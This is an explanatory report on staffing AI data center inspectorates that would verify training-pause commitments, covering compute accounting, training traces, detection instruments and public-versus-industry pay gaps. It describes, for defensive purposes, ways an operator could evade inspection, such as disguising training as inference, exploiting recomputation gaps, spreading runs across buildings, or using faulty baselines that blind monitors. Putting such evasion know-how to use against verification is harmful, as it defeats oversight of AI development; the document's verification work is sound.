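# Recruiting Technically Competent AI Data Center Inspectors Against Industry Salaries

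## What would an AI data center inspector do, and why is the post hard to fill?

An AI data center inspector works inside the building where a company keeps its AI computers and checks that the company is using them as it has promised or as the law requires. The most important promise here is a pause commitment, in which a developer agrees to stop or limit training AI models under stated conditions, such as a test result that shows a model to be dangerous or a rival's agreement to stop at the same time. An inspectorate is a body whose staff check on site that companies or states are keeping such commitments. A resident inspector is one it posts to a single site for months or years, rather than sending on visits.

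Such promises can be very loose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes a pause but writes that the company would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. An outsider cannot tell when that condition holds. A more specific promise, such as to train nothing above a certain size, would give an outsider something to check, but someone would still have to check it, and at present that is mostly the company itself. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' own figures for computing power. None had an independent technical way to confirm those figures, or to confirm that a developer had disclosed all its training.

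Monitoring a data center from outside does not help inspectors much. A large training job draws a lot of electricity for a long time, and utilities already meter it, but a climate simulation or a financial model can draw power in much the same way. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Someone has to get closer to the machines to learn what they are doing.

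An inspector would look at clusters, which are sets of AI chips linked by a fast network so that they can work on one job. Distributed training means training one model on many chips at once. Each chip handles a share of the work and must keep exchanging results with the others, so the network between them is busy. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, such as the answer to a user's question. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that efficient inference takes dozens to low hundreds of closely linked chips, while large-scale training takes thousands. A pause would probably stop training and let inference continue, since customers depend on it. The inspector would then have to tell the two apart, which is difficult because both use the same basic arithmetic.

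### An ordinary week on site

Nobody seems to have held this job yet, so any account of its routine has to be pieced together. Most of this one comes from Scher and Thiergart. They write about treaties between states, with the United States and China in mind, but note that many of the same methods would work for a government checking on companies at home.

An inspector's week might begin with an inventory. Every AI chip in the building has a unique identifier, and the operator keeps a register of where each one is. The inspector draws a random sample from the register and checks in person that those chips are in their racks. Between counts, cameras pointed at the chips and monitoring of the doors guard against anyone removing, adding or swapping hardware. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would more likely install their own cameras than use the operator's, and cite nuclear arms treaties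 as a precedent for this kind of shared monitoring.

The inspector also checks the job records, in which the operator logs what its chips ran and for how long. For a training job, the log would include enough to repeat the work: the data, the settings, the random seed and the saved intermediate versions of the model. The inspector adds up the time recorded in the log, subtracts it from the time the chips had available, and judges whether the remainder is big enough to hide a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting".

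The computing that an inspector cannot verify could be enough for a banned training run. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours over a 30-day month. If the inspector can verify 90 percent of them, 720,000 chip-hours remain. At about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a plausible round figure for an Nvidia H100 in training, those hours amount to roughly 10^24 operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban outright any training run above that size. The log can also be misleading even if nothing in it is a lie. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run that the operator declares at 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheat could use the gap.

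The inspector can check the log against power and network readings, but these are weak evidence by themselves. Ansari cites software that recognized AI training from such readings with 95 percent accuracy, but this was in cooperative settings, and nobody had systematically tested the software against an operator trying to fool it. Scher and Thiergart suspect that an operator could disguise training as inference by accepting a slowdown of around 20 percent. They propose that the inspector read the code while the operator runs a permitted job, to confirm what the job is, and record the power draw and network traffic as a baseline. The inspector would then monitor the readings and ask to see the code again if they drift from the baseline or if the operator makes a major change to its software. Scher and Thiergart concede that an inspector may struggle to be sure that the code on display is the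 code the chips are running.

Some of the work involves no code. Scher and Thiergart favor dividing a cluster into small pods of, for example, 128 chips. Each pod's connection to the outside would be fast enough to carry the text of inference but too slow for distributed training. The inspector would then examine cables and network equipment, and the operator's software would stay private. Scher and Thiergart caution that advances in distributed training could defeat the method.

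The inspector would also interview staff, such as the engineer who scheduled a job or the technician who replaced a rack. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programs likely to be effective. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) rate the effectiveness of interviews as unclear because it depends on how well accomplices can lie. The second view seems safer for planning. An interviewer who knows how a cluster works will catch more bad answers than one who doesn't, which is one reason to care about who gets hired.

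At the end of the week the inspector reports discrepancies. Most would presumably have innocent causes, such as a dead chip or a job that crashed and restarted, and much of the skill is in telling these from the rest. The report should also include any refusal to answer. Baker and colleagues observe that an agreement can define non-cooperation as a violation in itself, and that nuclear non-proliferation practice already treats it as a sign of something worse.

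### What exists in December 2026

No government appears to have an inspectorate of this kind. The nearest American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. According to its mission page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center acts as the industry's main point of contact, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of what AI systems can do. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, issued in May 2026 under the center's earlier name, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing before release. Testing one model cannot show whether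 its developer is training another.

Ansari notes that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise tests models by agreement with developers rather than under a statute. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, works under a binding law, the EU's AI Act. The Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but the authorities again learn from the developer whether a model has crossed that threshold.

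The newer White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, and CAISSI, with $10 million a year, had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

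The closest thing to a resident inspector is an embedded evaluator, a private assessor from outside an AI company who has desk space and employee-like access inside it. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with some, and he wants a law that makes them part of the rules for the whole industry. For now, Anthropic admits them voluntarily.

### What the verification proposals say about inspectors

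Researchers who design verification schemes mostly hope to rely less on inspectors in the long run and more on chips that report on their own use. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms in a taxonomy and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari cites one estimate that chips that meter their own work would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years before enough of them are in service.

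Until then, people have to do the checking. Scher and Thiergart say that a verifier with more access can manage with less advanced technology, and that letting inspectors read the code needs no significant research. Under the 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips, and better hardware would later reduce the number of inspections. The draft forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility, so inspectors would have to cover far more than a few giant sites. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects a slower start. Belfield's domestic scheme begins with risk assessments before the largest training runs. Usage reports and data center audits come only in the third phase, with inspections by regulators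 to follow "in time". An international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would hold trial inspections as its last phase.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two rely on devices attached to them, such as network taps and power sensors. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews of personnel and national intelligence work, which rely on people but not on resident inspectors. The plan would still need people to install and guard the taps and sensors, and competent interviewers to question personnel.

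Inspectors need the most expertise when the developer's commitments are least restrictive. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, judges in the post *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for verification are not ready, so a training pause agreed now would probably require switching the data centers off. Inspectors and satellites would be among the means of checking. A shutdown is easy to inspect, mostly by checking for backup generators and reading the power meter. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two harder cases. In one, the verifier must establish that chips are only running permitted models. In the other, which Lui considers arguably more demanding, some training continues and the verifier must establish that it stays within agreed limits.

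The proposals offer little detail about who these inspectors would be. Scher and Thiergart's chapters on locating chips and checking their use specify cameras, registers and rights of access, but not an employer, a salary or a career path. One way they suggest to protect secrets is to have inspectors live on site and limit contact with their home country, which is a lot to ask of anyone with other job offers. The draft agreement's outline assigns a technical body to coordinate verification but does not cover how that body would hire. Baker and colleagues' summary list of open problems ranges from chip design to research funding and pilot programs. It does not include recruitment, though it omits the personnel layers altogether. Ansari's subject is hardware, so a staffing plan would be out of place there.

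### Skill, pay and independence

A careful technician could learn to match serial numbers and check seals, but reading an unfamiliar training program, or noticing that an engineer's explanation of a traffic spike makes no sense, takes someone who has done similar work. The obvious candidates are ML infrastructure engineers, who build and run the hardware and software used to train large models. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. They give the figure because they want a treaty to keep track of these people in case they join a secret project, but an inspectorate would have to recruit its experts from roughly the same pool.

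Pay is the second difficulty. The companies that employ these engineers pay far more than governments do, often partly in shares. A government that wants to compete soon reaches a pay cap, a legal limit on what a public body may pay an employee.

The third is independence. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. One suspected cause is the revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the firms it regulates. An inspector who hopes to work for the developer next year has a reason to let a doubtful reading pass. Years of friendly contact with the same engineers create a similar but weaker incentive.

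Each of these problems would be manageable alone, but the usual remedy for one tends to aggravate another. Inspectors hired from AI companies bring skill, but they also have friends in the industry and perhaps still own shares. A cooling-off period, during which a former inspector may not work for the industry, protects independence, but it makes the job least attractive to the people with the best outside offers, who will then want more money or stay away. Rotation, which moves inspectors to another site or post after a fixed time, limits familiarity but loses what an inspector has learned about one cluster's normal behavior. Secondment, a temporary loan of an employee who keeps a job with the home employer, could provide an expert on a company salary, but if the home employer is an AI developer, the inspector's next promotion depends on the industry under inspection.

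Raising pay would have the fewest side effects of this kind, though laws and budgets limit it. Hiring able beginners with no ties to the industry and training them on the job would be cheaper. But after a few years inside a large cluster, they would be the people its owner most wants to hire.

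## What must an inspector understand about distributed training?

Training a language model means repeating one step hundreds of thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model and score its predictions. In the backward pass, they compute gradients, which show how to change each parameter, one of the billions of numbers that make up the model, to improve the score. An optimizer update then uses the gradients to adjust the parameters, and the next batch begins. A large run splits every step across thousands of chips, which have to exchange results and wait for one another. Most of the evidence an inspector can use comes from this communication and waiting.

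### How engineers split a run across chips

In the simplest method, data parallelism, every chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The copies would diverge if each chip used only its own gradients, so an operation called all-reduce averages the gradients across all chips before the update, as *ZipCCL* (2026) explains. In a common variant, fully sharded data parallelism, each chip stores only a slice of the model and collects the missing parameters from the others when it needs them.

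The biggest models don't fit on one chip, so engineers also divide the model. Tensor parallelism cuts each layer into pieces, and the chips that share a layer must combine their results through all-reduce operations before the next layer can start. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) counts four of these operations per layer. According to *RPEG* (2026), two of them occur in the forward pass, one after each half of the layer. This traffic is almost constant, so engineers usually keep the chips that share a layer inside one server.

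Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a block of consecutive layers. Each group passes its intermediate results to the next, so traffic runs mostly between neighbors. Expert parallelism suits models in which only a few specialized parts, called experts, process any given piece of text, and it places the experts on different chips. *Piper* (2026) describes two rounds of traffic in each expert layer, one to send the text to its experts and one to return the results, and in both rounds any chip may send to any other.

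Large runs combine several of these methods. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is old now but remains one of the fullest public accounts of a large run. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 chips. For most of the training, it divided each layer among 8 chips, divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and kept 128 copies of the model, which accounts for all the chips (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384). When Meta moved on to much longer texts, it also split each text among 16 chips and cut the copies from 128 to 8, which gives the same product. An inspector can do this multiplication for any job. If the numbers in the configuration file don't multiply to the number of chips the job was using, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

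A training run can also occupy more than one building. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that spans several. Messages between buildings take about 30 times as long as messages within a rack, so Meta keeps each copy of the model in one building or part of one and sends only gradients between buildings. A resident inspector with access to a single building could examine what looks like a complete training job and miss most of the run, so the inspection needs to include the cables that leave the building.

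### The traces a run leaves

Each kind of parallelism produces its own traffic pattern, as *The Life of a Token* (2026) points out, so a network engineer can often work out how a job is laid out from which chips exchange data. The volume of traffic can also help distinguish training from answering users. In the main Llama 3 configuration, each chip handled about 3.2 billion parameters, and Meta exchanged gradients at four bytes per parameter, so every chip had nearly 13 gigabytes of gradients to share at each step. Meta's figures for batch size and speed imply a step about every six seconds. By comparison, a thousand-word answer to a user is about six kilobytes.

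Electricity use rises and falls with each training step, as thousands of chips alternate in unison between heavy computing and a quieter phase in which they exchange gradients. The Llama 3 team saw power swing by tens of megawatts when all the chips paused or restarted at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts the normal rhythm at about one cycle a second, but it may be slower in the largest runs. Llama 3's steps took six seconds, and Salpekar and colleagues mention normal steps of about 20 seconds in their tests on very large clusters. An inspector needs to know a run's step time before trusting a detector that searches for a particular rhythm. Speed also varies for ordinary reasons, such as the heat of the day, which slowed Llama 3 training by 1 to 2 percent.

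The job records come from the scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs. One training run usually appears in them as many jobs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run on about 1,000 chips that was launched 28 times in ten days. Some of the restarts followed faults, and others let engineers change the training method. A novice who compares each job with a legal limit, without adding up the jobs that belong to the same run, will miss a run that exceeds the limit only in total.

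Checkpoints, the saved intermediate versions of the model, help show which jobs belong to the same run. A job that begins by loading the last checkpoint of an earlier job is continuing that job's run. Wan and colleagues report that checkpoints are typically saved every 30 minutes or every 100 steps. Training checkpoints also contain the optimizer's data, which can take several times as much memory as the model. Serving users doesn't require that data, so new copies of it in a cluster that supposedly only serves users would be hard to explain. Repeated step numbers are less suspicious. ByteDance's engineers, for example, sometimes go back a few steps after changing the code to confirm that the new version gives the same results.

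Scher and Thiergart propose that a verifier re-run parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. This is a strong check, but an inexperienced inspector might take a small numerical difference as proof of cheating. Ordinary training doesn't repeat exactly, even from the same checkpoint with the same data. To get identical results, Salpekar and colleagues had to switch off several features that make training faster.

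Failure logs are useful because large runs fail often. Llama 3 training stopped 466 times in one 54-day period. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, and about 78 percent of the other 419 came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Reliability has improved since. On a more recent job with about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight chips to a server, a 30-day run on 20,000 chips would have about 170 interruptions at the newer rate and about 280 at the Llama 3 rate. An inspector would have reason to question a log of such a run that listed only a dozen.

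It would not be proof, though. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a 100,000-chip run has a failure every 18 minutes, and with the usual method each failure can stop the whole run for ten minutes. They built a system in which the other copies of the model keep training while the damaged one restarts. Parts break just as often on such a system, but the whole run stops less often and the number of chips at work changes from hour to hour, so the inspector has to know which system produced the log.

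### Training, inference and the mixture of the two

Inference needs only the forward pass. Training adds the backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations, and the optimizer update. The two also differ in the rhythm of their power use. Software that serves users constantly adds and drops requests, and Kimpson and colleagues expect its power use to fluctuate irregularly. Training also runs closer to the electrical limit because the chips peak together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which training left about 3 percent of the rated power unused and inference about 21 percent.

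Reinforcement learning makes training much harder to tell apart from inference. Developers use it to improve a model's reasoning after the main training. The model writes many answers to a problem, a grading program or another model scores them, and the chips then adjust the model to make good answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that writing the answers took 84 percent of the time for a coding model and 91 percent for a mathematics model, and more than 95 percent when the answers could be longer. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured 49 to 58 percent on a different system, with answer lengths based on real user traffic. The share depends on the task and the software, but even at the low end, about half of a reinforcement learning run can look like inference.

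Generating answers and updating the model may happen in different places. *ReFlow* (2026) reports that developers increasingly use separate sets of machines for the two. An inspector in a hall that holds only the answer-generating machines would correctly measure inference, even though the hall is part of a training run. *CTRL* (2026) instead runs both activities on the same chips at the same time, which mixes their traces.

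An inspector has to trace where a model's answers go, because power readings alone can't be used to tell whether the answers are for users or for training. A commercial service sends its answers to users and normally keeps the same model until the next release. In reinforcement learning, the answers go to a grader and then to the machines that update the model, which repeatedly send new parameters back to the machines generating the answers. Someone who has built such a system would know where to look for this loop.

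The agreement also has to define what counts as training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this for the EU's AI Act. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in their compute totals. Without a similar rule in a pause commitment, inspectors and developers would argue about whether most of a reinforcement learning run was training.

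### How well instruments can classify the work

Several studies from 2026 found that instruments can recognize training under test conditions. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that chips already report once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, and it wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training. It did less well on some jobs designed to fool it. The operator's software normally delivers these readings, so the method also needs protection against tampering.

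Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identified workloads without relying on the operator's software. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, and their software used five-second recordings to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it. The optimizer update was the easiest part of training to recognize. The drawback is that fitting the probes requires access to the chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp think the regulator would probably have to monitor them on site continuously, which is one of the better technical arguments for resident inspectors.

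A meter on the whole building would be less intrusive. Kimpson and colleagues found that such a meter could detect at least 96 percent of training runs with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, if the operator was not trying to hide them. This begins to supply the false-alarm figures that Ansari found missing in April. But the data came from a simulation, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. Each test used five minutes of readings, so even at a 1 percent rate, a meter that ran all day would raise about three false alarms.

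*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used one H200 to test Scher and Thiergart's proposal to record permitted work as a baseline and look for departures from it. The method caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples of training and raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate, 20,000 chips with a monitor each would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. An inspector could not investigate each of these and would do better to look for many chips raising the alarm together.

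All this evidence comes from simulations or from machines with at most eight chips. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson included reinforcement learning among the training jobs, the case where an inspector would most want help.

### Checking a claim of 2 × 10^25 operations

Suppose an operator declares that 20,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, trained a model for 30 days at 40 percent utilization. Thirty days is 2.592 million seconds, so the total is

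20,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

This is twice the EU threshold for extra duties and about 20 times the limit in the draft international agreement. The arithmetic is easy, but any of the four numbers in it can be wrong.

To count the chips used in a training run, the inspector needs the hardware register, a physical sample of serial numbers and the scheduler's list of chips assigned to the job. A novice might count every chip in the cluster. Llama 3's cluster had about 24,000 chips, but training used at most 16,384, so that mistake would have raised the total by nearly half.

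An inspector needs the manufacturer's data sheet for the chip's speed and the training configuration for the number format. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, close to the 10^15 in the example, and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheets also advertise a doubled figure for matrices in which half the entries are zero, but large training runs rarely benefit from it, so using it usually overstates the speed. An inspector can also underestimate the speed by applying utilization to a sustained figure instead of the peak. *Democratizing AI* (2025) cites a sustained speed of 813 trillion for a related Nvidia chip with the same advertised peak. Operators normally state utilization as a share of that peak, so taking 40 percent of 813 trillion counts part of the shortfall twice and gives an estimate 18 percent too low.

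A novice is most likely to go badly wrong on utilization. Standard monitoring tools display "GPU utilization", the share of time the chip was doing anything at all, which can be close to 100 percent in a healthy run. The calculation should use the share of the chip's peak speed that went into useful work, which was 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes 40 percent when it estimates how large a machine a known run required. Entering 100 percent instead would raise the result from 2.1 × 10^25 to 5.2 × 10^25.

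Even the right kind of figure needs checking. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Nvidia engineers, describes a 288-chip job that reported 54 percent utilization when counters on the chips showed 26 percent. The error came from training software that used a formula unsuited to the model's unusual design, not from cheating. The paper's own measure multiplies the share of time a chip's matrix units are active by the chip's clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. If the units are active half the time at 80 percent of full clock speed, the chip scores 40 percent. In controlled tests, this measure came within two percentage points of the true value after a correction, though the match was looser across 608 real training jobs. The counters also include operations that chips repeat to save memory, which the usual utilization figure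 leaves out, so the two can differ without any dishonesty.

A single average for utilization can also mislead. *EngGPT2* (2026) includes the developer's own compute calculation for the AI Act, in which utilization fell from 21 percent in the main phase to 14 percent and then 8 percent in later ones. The developer calculated compute for each phase separately and added the results. An inspector should ask for the same breakdown.

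The inspector checks the run's duration by comparing the scheduler's start and stop times with the failure log. Meta reported that Llama 3 training was productive more than 90 percent of the time, and ByteDance reported up to 97 percent for a three-month job on 9,600 chips. If the 20,000 chips in the example were productive for 90 percent of the month, the total falls to about 1.9 × 10^25. Before making this reduction, the inspector has to ask whether the 40 percent figure already accounts for stoppages, to avoid subtracting them twice.

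An inspector can also calculate the total independently, and according to PPC Land the Commission accepts either method. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For a model with 400 billion parameters, 2.1 × 10^25 operations is enough for about 8.6 trillion tokens. At 16 million tokens a step, as in most of Llama 3's training, that is roughly 540,000 steps, or one every 4.8 seconds for 30 days. The inspector can compare the parameter count and step numbers with the checkpoints, and the step time with the network traffic. If the traffic shows a step every ten seconds, something in the declaration is wrong.

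For a model with experts, this method should include only the parameters active for each token, because including all of them could inflate the estimate several times over. *Democratizing AI* found that a standard formula of this type matched counted operations, but Pedersen and colleagues' 288-chip job shows how a new design can make such a formula fail. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the AI Act, also warns that compute is hard to estimate for complex designs.

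### Which tasks need which skills

Nobody has tested inspectors on this work, so matching tasks to skills is partly guesswork. The matching below is based on how companies describe running distributed training jobs.

| Task | Main skill | What software or an AI assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Match serial numbers to racks; check seals and cameras | Hardware inventory | Compare scanned labels with the register |
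| Fit and test power probes | Hardware inventory, plus electrical training | Spot faulty readings |
| Trace cables and find which racks share a fast network | Network engineering | Draw the declared map for a person to check |
| Recognize a job's layout from its traffic | Network engineering | Sort the common patterns |
| Reconcile job records with available chip-hours | Cluster operations | Nearly all of it |
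| Recalculate a declared compute total | Cluster operations | Do the sums and question odd inputs |
| Follow a run through its checkpoints | Cluster operations | Link the files and list the gaps |
| Judge whether a failure log is plausible | Cluster operations | Count and sort the failures |
| Decide which machines belong to a reinforcement learning run | Frontier training | Trace where answers and parameters go |
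| Judge an unusual explanation for lost time or low utilization | Frontier training | Suggest possible causes |
| Question the engineers who ran the job | Frontier training | Prepare questions; compare answers with the logs |

Only the last three rows seem to need people who have run very large jobs, for example to interpret low utilization. Pedersen and colleagues found that training utilization on a group of Nvidia's own clusters averaged about 20 percent over two weeks, when 35 to 50 percent would be healthy. An operator who reports 20 percent may be hiding something or may simply have inefficient software, and an inspector can't easily tell which without a sense of what the job should have achieved. According to Baker and colleagues, building a tool to predict a job's best possible utilization and power use is an open research problem.

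Sometimes a defective chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions involving such corrupted numbers to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines behind one such fault. An operator's claim to have lost two days to a fault like this is believable, but the inspector should know what evidence a real investigation would leave behind.

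Few people get this experience, even inside the companies. Llama 3 training needed significant manual intervention only three times in those 54 days, because automatic systems dealt with the rest. Companies probably pay the most to keep the engineers who handle such cases.

### What AI assistants can and cannot take over

Some of the expert work is already automated. Salpekar and colleagues' tool for finding the cause of a stalled job identified the right server in 97.8 percent of about 1,500 failures introduced on purpose, and narrowed the search to a few candidates in the rest. Meta built the tool for its own engineers, who had no reason to give it false data.

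As of late 2026, general AI models can also write a program that reconciles a month of job records, summarize thousands of failure reports and explain unfamiliar training code. An inspector with cluster experience and a good AI assistant could probably do much of the work that needed a specialist two years ago. Plans for an inspectorate should take this help into account.

The strongest AI models come from the companies under inspection, so an inspector examining one of them would have to rely on that company's model or send its confidential code to a competitor's. The inspectorate could instead run an openly available model on its own computers, though that model would be somewhat less capable. Either way, an AI assistant that reads only the operator's files can find contradictions in them but can't tell whether they are genuine. Someone still has to check them against the serial numbers,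 cables and meters in the building.

The inspector must also know how the tools fail. In Kimpson's experiment, faulty reference recordings could make the monitor miss training while it raised no alarms on permitted work, so it appeared to work perfectly. Running a known training job and checking that the alarm goes off exposed some of these failures but not all. An inspector therefore needs to know how the recordings were made, who was present and which kinds of permitted work they cover. An assistant's calculations can also be wrong, and someone who has never worked out a compute total by hand is unlikely to notice that the assistant used the doubled speed from the data sheet.

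This suggests that the inspectorate should hire mostly people who have operated clusters, give them good tools, and keep a small group with frontier experience to handle difficult cases from many sites. Universities, national laboratories and cloud providers also employ cluster operators, so the inspectorate could recruit most of its staff without bidding for AI developers' engineers, though it would still have to bid for the small group.

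## How large is the pay gap?

The pay gap depends mostly on the job. Technicians who maintain AI chips often earn about what a government would pay them. An engineer who runs training at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models) earns a salary roughly twice the highest ordinary US federal salary, and also receives shares that can be worth more than their salary.

### What governments pay

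The US government pays most of its office and technical staff on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades of ten steps each. An experienced engineer would probably enter at grade 13, 14 or 15. In NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages*, grade 13 starts at $90,925 and grade 15 runs from $126,384 to $164,301. These figures exclude locality pay, a supplement for expensive areas. Around San Francisco, the supplement is 46.34 percent, according to FEDweek's *Salary Table 2026-SF*.

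That supplement would raise pay at the top of grade 15 to about $240,000, but federal law caps the total at the pay of a certain rank of senior official. The cap is $197,200 for 2026, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*. Around San Francisco, grade 15 reaches the cap at the third step, so the top eight steps all pay the same and an engineer could work there for years without a raise.

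CAISSI's parent, the Commerce Department, has separate pay bands for some of its staff, but these also stop at $197,200, according to its *Special Pay Tables* (2026). Some senior technical posts pay up to $228,000, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST*, and special laws let a few agencies pay more. My Federal Retirement, an advice site for federal employees, expects General Schedule rates to stay at their 2026 levels in 2027.

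Most offers at the UK's AI Security Institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000, or about $85,000 to $189,000 at an assumed rate of $1.30 to the pound. The top of that range is close to the American cap. Each offer consists of a base salary and a technical allowance, and the government adds a pension contribution of 28.97 percent of the base. In 2024, the EU AI Office advertised its first technology specialist jobs as contract agent posts. Contract agents are paid on scales that apply across the EU's institutions, so the office had little room to adjust salaries to the market for AI engineers.

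The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employs the best-known international inspectors, who check nuclear sites. The salary starts at $71,335 in IAEA's *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)* and at $103,165 in IAEA's *Senior Inspector(P5)*. Both salaries are tax-free, and both contracts last 36 months. The agency adds a "post adjustment" for the cost of living, which in IAEA's advert for a different post was $45,680 on a base of $86,027, or 53 percent. At the same percentage, the senior inspector would start at about $158,000. An engineer in California would need a taxed salary of well over $200,000 to take home that much.

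### What companies pay for four jobs

Companies' job adverts are the best public guide to their salaries. They usually list a range for base pay and mention shares, but not how many.

The first job is data center technician, the closest match to an inspector who counts chips and checks seals. Google advertises salaries of $61,500 to $86,000 for *Data Center Technician I*, $78,500 to $110,000 for *Data Center Technician II* and $95,000 to $134,000 for *Data Center Technician III*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which posts resident inspectors at nuclear plants, has similar pay ranges for its staff around Dallas. The NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* lists $67,100 to $87,235 for grade 9, $81,186 to $105,547 for grade 11 and $97,307 to $126,502 for grade 12. Google also offers a bonus and shares, but a government could hire these technicians on its ordinary pay scale.

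OpenAI pays its technicians more. OpenAI's *Datacenter Hardware Operations Technician, AI Compute Infrastructure* lists a range of $86,400 to $228,000 for a post in Abilene, Texas. *Datacenter Networking Technician, AI Compute Deployment* offers $157,000 to $302,000 plus shares for a more senior post at the same site. The middle of that range is above the federal cap. The senior post requires at least seven years' experience. It also requires five days a week on site, so the working conditions would be much like a resident inspector's.

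Network and cluster engineers could trace cables and reconcile job records. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Core Network Engineering* offers $230,000 to $342,000. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Frontier Clusters Infrastructure* offers $230,000 to $490,000 for keeping the largest training clusters running. OpenAI's *Systems Engineer (Network / Storage / Systems)* (2026) offers $335,000 to $455,000. All three jobs also come with shares. Even the lowest of these salaries is above the $228,000 that the US government can pay its senior technical staff.

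Salaries for ML infrastructure engineers at large technology companies can start close to the federal cap. Google's *Staff Software Engineer, TPU Machine Learning Supercomputer* (2026) calls for eight years of software experience to work on machines that join thousands of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. It pays $207,000 to $300,000 plus shares, and the bottom of that range is only about $10,000 above the cap.

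The same kind of engineer earns much more at a frontier lab. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra* (2026) lists a salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for work on reinforcement learning infrastructure. Anthropic advertises $405,000 to $485,000 for infrastructure engineers in general. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Research Infrastructure* (2026) offered $405,000 to $625,000 for someone who could lead long projects alone. These jobs also offer shares on top of salary.

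An average pay gap across these jobs would be a bad guide for a budget. Suppose an inspectorate has 50 technicians, 40 cluster engineers and 10 frontier specialists. The technicians' gap is zero if they come from employers like Google. Suppose also that the government pays the engineers and specialists $197,200 each, and that their outside salaries are the midpoints of the Google range ($253,500) for engineers and the general Anthropic range ($445,000) for specialists. The gap is then about $56,000 for each engineer and $248,000 for each specialist. Closing these gaps would cost about $4.7 million a year, with more than half going to the ten specialists.

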